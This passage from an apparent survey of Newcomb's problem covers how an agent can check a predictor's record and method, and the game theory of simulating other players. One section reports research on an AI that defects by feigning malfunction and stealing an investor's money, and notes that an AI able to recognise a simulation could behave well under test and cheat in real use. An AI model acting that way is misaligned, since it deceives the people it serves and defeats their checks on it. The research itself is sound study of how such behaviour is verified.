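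A predictor with a modest record may be guessing about many of the players. The evil genius would be right 60% of the time if she read a fifth of the players perfectly and guessed about the rest. If she were right 99.99% of the time, she could be guessing about at most one player in 5,000. A player who claims to be that one would need evidence, and her confidence that she is reasoning freely isn't enough, because the players whom the predictor read correctly probably felt the same.

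### Mackie's and Bermúdez's doubts

Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could ever have the beliefs that Newcomb's problem requires. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" fits everything that people naturally take the problem to involve. José Luis Bermúdez is less sure that Mackie considered every possibility, but he argued in 2018 that none of the real-life cases proposed so far is a Newcomb problem, because he thinks EDT and CDT must disagree in a real one. As Gallow explains his view, someone in a realistic case can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she acts. Her choice then adds nothing to what she knows about it, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra money.

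Bermúdez ended with a challenge to describe a case in full, including how and why a rational agent could come to have the required probabilities. Neal responds by describing a predictor that sorts people into groups, using ordinary biographical facts and perhaps crude brain measurements, and forecasts from how often each group has taken one box. He argues that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so it would be surprising if they didn't also differ in how often they take one box. A player who doesn't know which group she is in, or how her group tends to choose, can still learn something about the forecast from her own choice.

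Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to his scheme. A player who grew up with fringe religious beliefs may think her mind works differently from other people's. Another may think of a seemingly clever new argument for taking both boxes and doubt that anyone could have foreseen it. The predictor can reduce this danger by keeping its groups secret, or by making them so narrow that a trait the player thinks is unusual is common in her group. Neal admits that private knowledge might still spoil a real attempt, but says it is enough for his purposes that people can easily imagine a case where it doesn't.

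This is a fair answer to Bermúdez, though it works by keeping players ignorant of things they might have found out. It is less effective against Mackie, whose target was a highly accurate predictor. Neal's method can reach at most 77% accuracy in one of his worked examples and 71% in another. That is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, but far from the near certainty that Nozick had in mind. Neal leaves out the perfect predictor, partly because he can't see how a player could ever be sure she had met one. Even a thousand correct predictions in a row would not prove that a predictor is perfect, since one that is 99.7% accurate has about a 5% chance of such a run.

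Sharing these doubts does not necessarily make it rational for an agent to take both boxes. Maitzen and Wilson point out that taking both is the only rational option for someone who doesn't believe that the contents depend on a prediction of her choice. This is clearly right if she rules out such dependence. If she only thinks it unlikely, an evidentialist's answer depends on how unlikely she thinks it is. At R = 0.9, she can be 99% sure that Bermúdez is right about her situation, and her remaining 1% credence is still eight times what she needs for one-boxing. She needs to know how far a record should raise or lower that credence, which depends on how she came by the record.

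### Selected and invented records

A man with no ability to predict anything can show somebody a perfect forecasting record. Before each of ten football matches, he writes to 1,024 people to say whether the home team will win. He varies the letters so that each person receives a different combination of ten yes-or-no answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so whatever the results, exactly one person gets ten correct forecasts. Another ten people get nine, and 45 get eight.

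The recipient of ten correct forecasts has checked each one against the result. The run still gives her some evidence that the man can predict, because her chance of receiving it from him was only 1 in 1,024, the same as with a sender who guessed. The trick works better on a newcomer to whom the man introduces her. He was certain to end up with one such witness, so her story, though true, gives the newcomer no reason to think he can predict. The newcomer would need to know how many other people received letters and how those forecasts turned out.

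An agent considering a predictor's record is often in the newcomer's position. Suppose that before learning of any record, she has 1% credence that the predictor is genuine, with an accuracy of 0.9 for each choice. She then learns that it has been right ten times out of ten. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for a genuine predictor and 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, for one that tosses a coin.

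First, suppose she checked the ten games herself, having chosen them in advance, so that a predictor without skill could only have guessed. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that it is genuine becomes

(0.01 × 0.349) / (0.01 × 0.349 + 0.99 × 0.00098) ≈ 78%.

Now suppose she has only the predictor's word for it. She gives 10% credence to its being a fraud who would claim ten successes whatever had happened, and the remaining 89% to its being an honest guesser. Her credence becomes

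(0.01 × 0.349) / (0.01 × 0.349 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.00098) ≈ 3.3%.

The report has tripled her credence that the predictor is genuine, but it has also made her about 96% sure that she is dealing with a fraud.

Longer records widen the difference. Twenty checked successes would make her 99.9% sure that the predictor was genuine, but no reported record could take her much above 9%, because she began by thinking a fraud ten times as likely as a genuine predictor, and a fraud can claim any record a genuine one might have. A report that is too good can even lower her confidence. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.9 has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being right 100 times in a row, so a report of that run would make her almost certain that she was not dealing with a genuine predictor of that accuracy.

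For an evidentialist with a million dollars at stake, even 3.3% is far above the break-even credence of 0.125%, and one-boxing is ahead by almost $26,000. But the record wasn't what persuaded her, since her original 1% was already enough. Checking makes a difference to her choice when the prize is smaller or when she starts out more skeptical:

| Credence before the record | After ten reported successes | After ten checked successes |
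|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 3.4% |

If the opaque box might hold only $10,000, the break-even credence is 12.5%. An agent whose credence began at 1% should then take both boxes after hearing the report, but only one box after checking. The same is true of an agent who began at 0.01%, even if the box might hold $1,000,000.

The checked figures depend on the assumption that an unskilled predictor tosses a coin, and Levi's distinction shows why this can be a mistake. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and that the only alternative to a genuine predictor is one that forecasts two-boxing for everyone. The blanket forecaster has a 0.99¹⁰ chance, or about 90%, of being right ten times running, compared with 35% for the genuine predictor. Ten checked successes should therefore lower her credence in a genuine predictor from 1% to about 0.4%. One correct forecast about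 a one-boxer would be far stronger evidence of a genuine predictor, because the blanket forecaster could never have made it.

A record can also mislead when someone chooses the forecasting rule after seeing the results. The MIT program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment was made up, but they later searched for a rule that could have predicted people's choices from their earlier answers. The rule they found would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that this probably overstates how well the rule would do with new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested it on the same 40 participants. An agent who hears of a 70% record needs to know whether the predictor made its forecasts before or after the choices.

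### Why an honest predictor may have to begin with a lie

On Neal's account, even a genuine predictor may need to fake evidence of its accuracy at first, so faked evidence doesn't always show that a predictor has no skill. To forecast from past choices, the predictor has to know how often people of each kind take one box when they believe they face an accurate predictor. It can't just ask them, because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what they do when the money is real. It has to put them in front of the boxes and convince them that it is accurate before it is, for example by bribing witnesses.

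The accuracy that the predictor announces may affect what people do. Some players might take one box if they think the predictor is right 90% of the time, but both if they think it is right 60% of the time. The predictor therefore has to find an accuracy that it can achieve with people who believe it has that accuracy. If it tells its first subjects that it is right 90% of the time, but is right about only 75% of them, it can't start the real game by announcing 90%. It also can't be sure of reaching 75% with people who have been told 75%, so it has to recruit a new group, announce a lower number than before and try again.

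Neal concedes that the search might fail. People told that the predictor is 70% accurate might choose in ways that allow only 65% accuracy, those told 65% might allow only 60%, and so on down to 50%, which is no better than chance. He thinks this is unlikely. Players who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often, but he sees little reason for them to become harder to tell apart. If he is right, the predictor can truthfully announce some figure above 50.05%.

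A true record can therefore go out of date when people's beliefs about the predictor change. Results from players who thought it was 60% accurate don't establish how well it will do with players who have heard it is 90% accurate. If a newspaper exposed the predictor's early deception, players who read the story might choose differently, and the predictor would have to gather its data again.

Once the predictor has found a suitable figure, it may have to go on faking evidence for the first few real players, whose results it can then cite honestly to later ones. Neal points out that these later players correctly believe the predictor has accuracy R and have true evidence for their belief. They meet his requirement of good evidence, but the trial subjects heard much the same story and found it just as convincing. Suppose the predictor deceived 5,000 people before it played 1,000 real games.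 Someone who knows these numbers, but not which stage she has reached, should give only a one in six chance to being in a real game. If the contents of the box in the trials were unrelated to the subject's choice, an evidentialist would still take one box at those odds.

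## What the agent learns by seeing how the prediction is made

An agent who can't trust the predictor's record may try to find out how it makes its predictions. Learning that it relies on statistics about people like her can remove her reason for taking one box, while learning that it runs a simulation of her can give even a CDT agent a reason to take only one.

### A predictor that sorts people into groups

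In one of Neal's examples, the predictor sorts people into two groups. The large group is 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The small group is the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box.

If the predictor forecast two-boxing for everyone in the large group and one-boxing for everyone in the small group, it would be correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it has to randomize, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. Out of 1,000 people, 150 take one box, and the predictor is correct for 110 of them in the small group and between five and six in the large group. The other 850 take both boxes, and it is correct for 654 of them. Its accuracy is 77.0% for each choice, the highest equal accuracy these groups allow.

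What the agent should conclude depends on how much of this she knows:

| What the agent knows | Chance of the million if she takes one box | Chance of the million if she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the accuracy is 77% | 77% | 23% |
| The groups and the rule for each, but not her own group | 77% | 23% |
| The rule, and that she is in the large group | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| The rule, and that she is in the small group | 100% | 100% |

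Once she knows both her group and the rule for it, she knows the chance that the box is full, and she learns nothing more about it from her choice. An EDT agent then takes both boxes. The 45% of the small group who take both leave with $1,001,000 each.

The predictor can therefore publish its whole method and still influence an EDT agent's choice, provided she can't tell which group she is in. Neal thinks such ignorance is implausible if the groups depend on age or height but quite plausible if they depend on brain volume or gene variants.

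Higher accuracy doesn't protect the predictor if the agent finds out how it makes its predictions. In another of Neal's examples, 40% of one tenth of the population take one box, and nobody else does. The predictor can reach 94.1% accuracy by predicting one-boxing for 94.1% of that tenth and for nobody outside it. An agent who learns that she belongs to the tenth has a 94.1% chance of the million whether she takes one box or both.

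In the 77% example, an EDT agent should pay up to about $458,000 not to learn her group, assuming that her decision to look is no evidence about which group she is in. If she doesn't look, she takes one box and expects about $770,000. If she looks, she will take both, and she expects about $312,000 because the predictor fills about 31% of all boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein's agent paid $1 to avoid learning what was in the box, whereas this agent pays to avoid learning a fact about herself.

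### The philosophy student on the game show

The philosophy student who can infer that her box is empty comes from *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019). Two contestants appear on a game show with an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes only the opaque box and wins $1 million while the student's classmates scoff. Cassandra asks the student only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The student takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would otherwise have had nothing.

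The story seems meant to make her look foolish, but on Neal's reading she was right, since $1,000 was the most she could get.

Viger and colleagues defend one-boxing by comparing a decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop short will hit the ball badly, because the swing is a single movement. Similarly, they argue, a rational player's choice is part of a process that began before the interview, and her psychology causes both the forecast and the choice. She can't reliably get the million unless she is the kind of person who will follow through by leaving the $1,000.

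They accept that a player should take both boxes if the predictor's past successes were lucky guesses, and that a friend who takes the player's place at the last minute should do the same, since Cassandra never interviewed the friend. The philosophy student is closer to this friend than they allow. Cassandra would have made the same forecast for any of her classmates, so nothing specific to the student's reasoning affected what was in the box. The golf comparison works only if the predictor responds to how this player thinks, and a 99% record doesn't establish that.

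When she learns the method also matters. If she learns it after the interview, she can only draw conclusions from it. If she had known beforehand that the prediction depended on one question, she could have lied, and a CDT agent would have had as much reason to lie as anyone.

### The tickle defense

Knowing her group screens off the student's choice, which means that the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. Eells thought an agent could achieve the same thing through self-knowledge, without investigating the predictor. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out Eells's argument in symbols. C is whatever causes both the agent's act, A, and the state of the box, S. T is a full description of her beliefs and desires.

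1. C can affect what she does only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, the act is therefore equally likely with or without C: Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so for her T is certain, and Pr(A | C) = Pr(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so her act is no evidence about C.
4. C is the only link between the act and the box, so her act is no evidence about the box either: Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T).

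The tickle defense is named after an imagined agent who feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is there. Once he knows whether he feels the tickle, he learns nothing more about the million from his own choice. An EDT agent who accepts this argument therefore takes both boxes.

If Eells were right, no predictor of this kind could influence a self-aware EDT agent, whatever its record. But the common cause might affect which decision rule people follow, as well as what they believe and want. Neal imagines a version of the smoking lesion problem in which everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless in itself. The lesion makes people more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. Because everybody wants to smoke, the desire doesn't reveal who has the lesion, so deciding to smoke is still bad news.

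Eells had already argued that the cause can't work through a decision rule, because rational people all use the correct one. Neal answers that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people make lasting mistakes about decision theory, whichever side is right. Ahmed also thinks the lesion couldn't work through a decision rule, because it would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of the lesion. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone has heard of it. He also notes that Ahmed accepts a shared "mechanism of deliberation" in the prisoner's dilemma. The defense therefore seems to work against predictors that detect inclinations, but not against one that detects how people reason.

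The philosopher Simon Huttegger tries to explain how an agent acquires the self-knowledge that Eells took for granted. In his model, the agent leans towards an option, treats that leaning as evidence, recalculates, and repeats this until she settles. In Newcomb's problem, this leads an EDT agent to take both boxes. Khan shows that the method doesn't reconcile EDT and CDT in general. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities Tereza will be in tomorrow and will kill her if they meet. As soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks safer. If fleeing has a small drawback, she should stay according to simple EDT, but flee with a probability just under one half according to some versions of CDT. Huttegger's method makes the two theories agree here only with further assumptions that Khan finds questionable.

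### Pollock's genetic test

Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem*, argued that the usual arguments for taking one box and for taking two are both incomplete, and that considering how the predictor works supports a form of CDT. In a case that Neal recounts, the predictor relies on a gene with a one-box variant and a two-box variant, and the agent can take a test to learn which variant she has. Whatever the result, she would then know what the predictor did and should take both boxes. Pollock concluded that she should take both even without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it.

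Ahmed replied that the agent faces a different problem after the test. Her choice is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so she can consistently choose differently in the two cases. Insisting that only a change in her causal knowledge could matter would assume that EDT is wrong. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it means that the evidentialist will pay to stay ignorant.

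Pollock also claimed that if the two variants were equally common, a rational and informed agent would average $501,000 by taking both boxes. Neal objects that if rational agents can expect this, they don't believe that taking both will probably leave them with $1,000, so they don't face Newcomb's problem.

Neal prefers a messier example, a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in their churches, reading, cooking and family ties. A predictor is right 80% of the time, and it might be using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. He thinks that an agent who knew exactly how these facts were connected to her choice would take both boxes, and that she should do the same when she doesn't know. He suggests that people miss this because there are too many possible connections to imagine one by one. The argument will persuade anyone who already thinks that only causes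 matter. An evidentialist can give Ahmed's reply, however many connections there are.

### A predictor that simulates the agent

A predictor is unlikely to reach 99.99% accuracy using statistics about groups. Neal thinks such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of each player's thoughts and surroundings, because a choice may depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls the predictor's task "you-complete", meaning that anything that could do it reliably would have to contain a model detailed enough to be another copy of you.

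An agent who knows this can't be sure that she is the person in front of the real boxes. She may be the copy, running on the predictor's computer before the predictor has filled anything. Neal had made this point in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and in his 2026 paper he works out the consequences. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

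0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one box, as EDT does. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer whichever method the predictor uses, and that people find one-boxing intuitive because they imagine an accuracy that only a simulation could achieve.

The argument depends on several things that the agent may be unable to check:

- **The simulation is conscious.** Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If simulations have no experiences and she knows that she does, she can conclude that she is real, and CDT again recommends both boxes.
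- **She can't tell which one she is.** Nothing she sees or remembers may distinguish the deliberation room from a simulated one.
- **The copy cares about the real player's money.** A copy that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain, since the predictor will probably switch it off. The agent would then do best to decide as if she were real. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being that is never sure it is the copy.
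- **The copy wants what she wants.** If the predictor's model reasons as she does but has different aims, she can tell from her own aims that she isn't the model.

If s is her credence that she is the copy, CDT favors taking one box when s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, so s only has to be above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A CDT agent who didn't know the predictor's method would therefore have a reason to take one box even if she thought it only slightly likely that the predictor was running conscious simulations. Causal decision theorists can usually ignore the predictor's accuracy, but they have to consider whether its method involves such simulations.

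If the agent suspects that the predictor simulates her, halfers and thirders disagree about how likely she should think it is that she is the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. There is therefore one agent on heads and two on tails. Halfers say she should still think heads and tails equally likely, which gives her a one in four chance of being the simulation. Thirders count each of the three possible agents equally, which gives her a one in three chance. With Newcomb's prizes, the dispute doesn't affect her choice, because CDT favors one-boxing by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,700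 for a thirder.

Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even when the predictor doesn't simulate her, on the grounds that anything certain to act as she does should count as a copy. They extend the approach to many other problems and prove that CDT can then agree with the best policy chosen in advance. But in some cases where the environment's response to the agent's policy changes abruptly, no reasonable view about who she might be makes CDT agree with the best advance policy.

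Knowing more about the method can change the best choice again. Suppose the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. Neal calculates that an agent whose copies randomize as she does should take both boxes about one time in 6,000, which raises her expected winnings by eight cents.

No one knows whether a person could be simulated this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, though a rougher one might be good enough. A program on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to predict, because the predictor can run an exact duplicate in the same artificial surroundings. Neal leaves open whether the two runs would be two conscious beings or one, and so whether his conclusion applies to such programs. He also sets aside the possibility that there is no real player and no money, which he admits would be a serious worry in practice. This possibility shouldn't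 affect her decision, because neither choice would then earn anything.

### Why the predictor can't always announce its forecast

The most direct check would be to see the forecast itself before choosing. Viger and colleagues discuss a version in which the player looks into the opaque box first. This shows her the forecast, and she can now respond to it. There are four ways she might do so:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Which forecasts would be correct |
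|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 | One-boxing only |
| Takes both | Takes both | Two-boxing only |
| Leaves the $1,000 | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Leaves the $1,000 | Neither |

Viger and colleagues call the player in the last row a defier. She does the opposite of whatever forecast the predictor shows her, so no forecast it shows her can be right, even if it foresees exactly how she would respond to each one. If the predictor must show its forecasts and be right 99% of the time, at most one player in a hundred can be a defier.

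The player in the third row has the opposite problem. She will do whatever the predictor forecasts, so the predictor decides how much she wins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how a predictor that shares its forecasts can manipulate an agent by choosing which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to tell her. A predictor that wanted to save money could show every such player an empty box and still always be correct.

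A record of announced forecasts can therefore be perfect without showing any ability to predict. If a thousand players of this kind each saw an empty box and took both boxes, the predictor was right a thousand times because the players responded to what it showed them. An agent who wants evidence of the predictor's skill should look at forecasts that the players couldn't see.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

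An agent who knows the predictor's program and has enough computing power can run it to learn the forecast without being told. She then treats the forecast as a known fact and takes both boxes whatever it is. But a predictor can foresee this, and it leaves the opaque box empty. She gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent who had to choose without knowing the forecast might have won the million. This problem is called "agent simulates predictor".

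*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a LessWrong post by orthonormal, compares a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent succeeds with one in which she fails. In both, the agent and the predictor are programs that search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of her actions would earn $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which she finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what she will do. One program uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and has time to search for very long proofs. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only for proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false.

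In the successful version, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more time. She can't follow the predictor's whole search, but she can prove that its conclusions are true and that it has time to trace her computation to the end, so the predictor will forecast one-boxing exactly when she takes one box. She finds a proof that taking one box earns $1,000,000 and no proof that anything earns more, so she takes one box and the predictor fills it.

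In the unsuccessful version, the agent and the predictor swap limits, so the agent has time to trace the predictor's entire search and establish what is in the box. If it is full, she can prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If it is empty, she can prove that taking both earns $1,000, and she finds no proof of anything better. She takes both in either case, and the predictor can prove this within its limit.

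The successful agent knows that the predictor's reasoning is reliable but not what the predictor concluded, while the unsuccessful agent knows the conclusion but can't show from her axioms that the reasoning is reliable. A commenter on the post notes that one could defend her two-boxing on these grounds, but still finds it worrying that she can prove that taking one box would earn nothing.

She might do better by deciding in advance to ignore the result of the calculation, as an updateless agent would. This would work only if the predictor could tell that she would keep to her decision. Proof-searching agents of the kind described here don't automatically make such a decision, because they act on the first proof they find.

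### Ways of proving a prediction

A good proof would therefore establish facts about the predictor without revealing the forecast to the agent before she chooses. The available methods cover different parts of what she needs to verify.

The predictor can leave its forecast in a sealed envelope with someone both sides trust, or publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the forecast without revealing it. The string must incorporate random data, because there are only two possible forecasts and the agent could otherwise compute the string for each and see which one matched. When the predictor opens the forecast afterwards, the agent learns that it existed before she chose, but not whether it took any skill, since the predictor could have sealed the result of a coin toss. She also needs to know that there was only one envelope, because a predictor who sealed both forecasts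 could open whichever turned out to be right. Comparing the forecast with the contents of the box is only a weak test of the payoff rule. A host who filled boxes by coin toss would match the forecast half the time in a single game, and would match all ten forecasts in ten games about once in 1,024 times.

An auditor can prevent the predictor from inventing successes or hiding its failures by registering every game in advance, holding the sealed forecasts and inspecting the boxes. If the auditor reports results for one-boxers and two-boxers separately, the record establishes the predictor's accuracy in general. The agent can apply that record to herself only as far as she resembles past players, and to today's game only if the auditor is still supervising.

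The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, so cooperation is an equilibrium, which he called a program equilibrium. This test is fragile because a trivial difference between the two programs makes both defect. Later researchers designed FairBot, a program that instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs.

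If a predictor's program both makes the forecast and fills the box, an agent who reads the program can confirm that it makes a prediction and that the payoff depends on that prediction. She may also see how well the program models her. She needs some assurance that this is the program that runs, and she must avoid computing its output. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing the data behind it, could show that a particular program produced a sealed forecast while keeping the forecast hidden.

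| Means of proof | Accurate in general | Accurate for this agent | A prediction was made | The payoff depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast, opened afterwards | Only over many games | No | Yes, though perhaps by coin toss | Only over many games |
| Audited record | Yes | Only if past players resemble her | In past games | In past games, if the auditor inspects the boxes |
| Shared source code | Usually only with testing | Yes, if she can see how it models her | Yes, if this is the code that runs | Yes, if the same code fills the box |

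**Conditional disclosure.** Either side may be reluctant to show its code. An agent who reveals her code becomes easier to blackmail, and a predictor that reveals its code may let her compute the forecast. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied programs that can commit to disclosing private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. A predictor could use such a commitment to reveal its method only to agents whose code shows that they won't calculate the forecast, and an agent could reveal her code only to a predictor whose program never makes threats. What they disclose determines which of the four facts can be verified. Conditional disclosure also requires that each side can already read the other's commitments. It can therefore limit the harm from sharing code, but it can't give an agent her first reliable information about a predictor she can't inspect.

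## What game theory says when prediction is hidden, costly or noisy

Most of the predictors described so far forecast every player's choice and then fill a box or send a letter according to a fixed rule. A predictor with interests of its own would also decide whether a forecast is worth making and whether to act on it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treats such a predictor as a second player. Its solutions are equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In equilibrium, each side knows how often the other predicts or cheats, but not what the other has done this time. An agent can therefore respond sensibly to a prediction she can't verify, provided both sides have settled on the same equilibrium.

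### Paying to predict an AI

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of an investor, Alice, who has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI system to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it pretends to malfunction and siphons off the whole $150,000. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars:

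| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted the AI, Bobble would earn more by having it defect. She foresees this and walks out, so neither earns anything.

Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, and she will trust it only if it is going to cooperate. The AI either can't tell whether anyone has simulated it or can't act on that information.

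In equilibrium, Alice can't simulate every time. If Bobble knew that she always did, it would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But if she always trusted it, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. A player will randomize between two options only if they are worth the same to that player, and this condition determines the probabilities.

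Let δ be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects:

- 25(1 − δ) − 100δ = 25 − 125δ from trusting blindly.
- 25(1 − δ) − 7 = 18 − 25δ from simulating.

These are equal when 100δ = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Both options are then worth $16,250 to her.

Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 either way. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two expected payoffs are equal when 150t = 25, so she trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6. Bobble's expected payoff is $25,000.

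Bobble never learns whether Alice simulated its AI on a given occasion, but the possibility that she did makes the AI cooperate 93% of the time. The secrecy is essential because an AI that could recognize a simulation could cooperate in it and then take the money in the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this may become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable, and that the other side might share fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

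Alice's ability to predict the AI doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the game also has an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, simulating it costs Alice more than she can expect to gain, so she walks out without simulating it. The AI then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

Repeating the calculation with other prices gives a less obvious result:

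| Cost of simulating | Chance that the AI defects | Chance that Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 5/6 | $0 |

When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble becomes more honest, because a smaller risk of theft is now enough to make simulating worthwhile for Alice. But she doesn't simulate more often, because her frequency has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer. Kovařík and colleagues prove that equilibria of such games generally behave this way, except at a limited number of prices where they change abruptly. In this game, the cooperative equilibrium disappears when simulation costs more than $20,000. An agent who hears that prediction has become cheap therefore can't infer that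 anyone is more likely to be predicting her.

### When the ability to predict does harm

In the trust game, both sides would gain if Bobble could visibly bind itself to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where both sides would gain from such a commitment, apart from some cases that involve ties, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the predictor's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation may help only one side. For example, if two players each pick a number and the predictor wins when the numbers match, only the predictor can gain from simulation.

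A predictor can also lose by being able to predict. In another of their games, each cell gives the predictor's payoff and then the agent's:

| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the agent plays left, which earns her more whatever the predictor does. The predictor responds with down, so she gets 1 and he gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the agent plays right, knowing that the predictor will see this and respond with up. She then gets 2 and he gets 1. Because his accuracy works to her advantage here, he would like to prove that he can't predict her.

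The ability to predict can even hurt both sides. Suppose two people could found a company that would earn each of them 100. She would keep her profits in an account with a four-letter password, which he could try to guess. With 456,976 possibilities and jail for a wrong guess, he wouldn't try. But if he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither of them earns the 100.

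### An agent whose choice is partly random

In the 2023 model, a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns only the probability of each choice. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it is useless.

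This version of the trust game uses slightly different figures. Alice lends $100,000 to the owner of a robot, which either makes a profit of $40,000 for them to split or steals the loan. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. An owner who planned to supply a robot that always cooperates could instead supply one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would still trust it after simulating it, because she would still expect to gain.

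The owner can lower the figure further. At 85%, Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot just covers the $2,000 she pays for the simulation. But once she has paid, the money is gone whatever she decides, so it no longer affects her choice. The owner can therefore go down to about 83.3%, where her expected gain in thousands of dollars, 20 × 0.833 − 100 × 0.167, is roughly zero. Alice then has no reason to pay for a simulation. Without one she can't trust the robot, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

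Alice learns the robot's true probabilities, so in one sense her accuracy is perfect. That accuracy doesn't help her, because the owner can use it to work out how much cheating she will tolerate. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. They prove that this kind of simulation can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both players in any such game, provided the simulated player's responses don't leave both players worse off than necessary.

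The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, without the robot being able to tell. Partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and lets it steal only $25,000 if it doesn't. After a simulation, she prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. The owner wants full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate at or above that figure.

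In the resulting equilibrium, he usually supplies the 88.2% robot but sometimes supplies one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. When simulation costs $2,000, he supplies the robot that always steals 8% of the time, and she simulates about 31% of the time. She expects about $3,400 and he expects about $17,200, so both do better than if she had walked out.

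Unpredictable randomness can also protect cooperation. A founder with a randomly generated password can join the company without fear, because simulating her reveals only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every game.

### Blackmail as a simulation game

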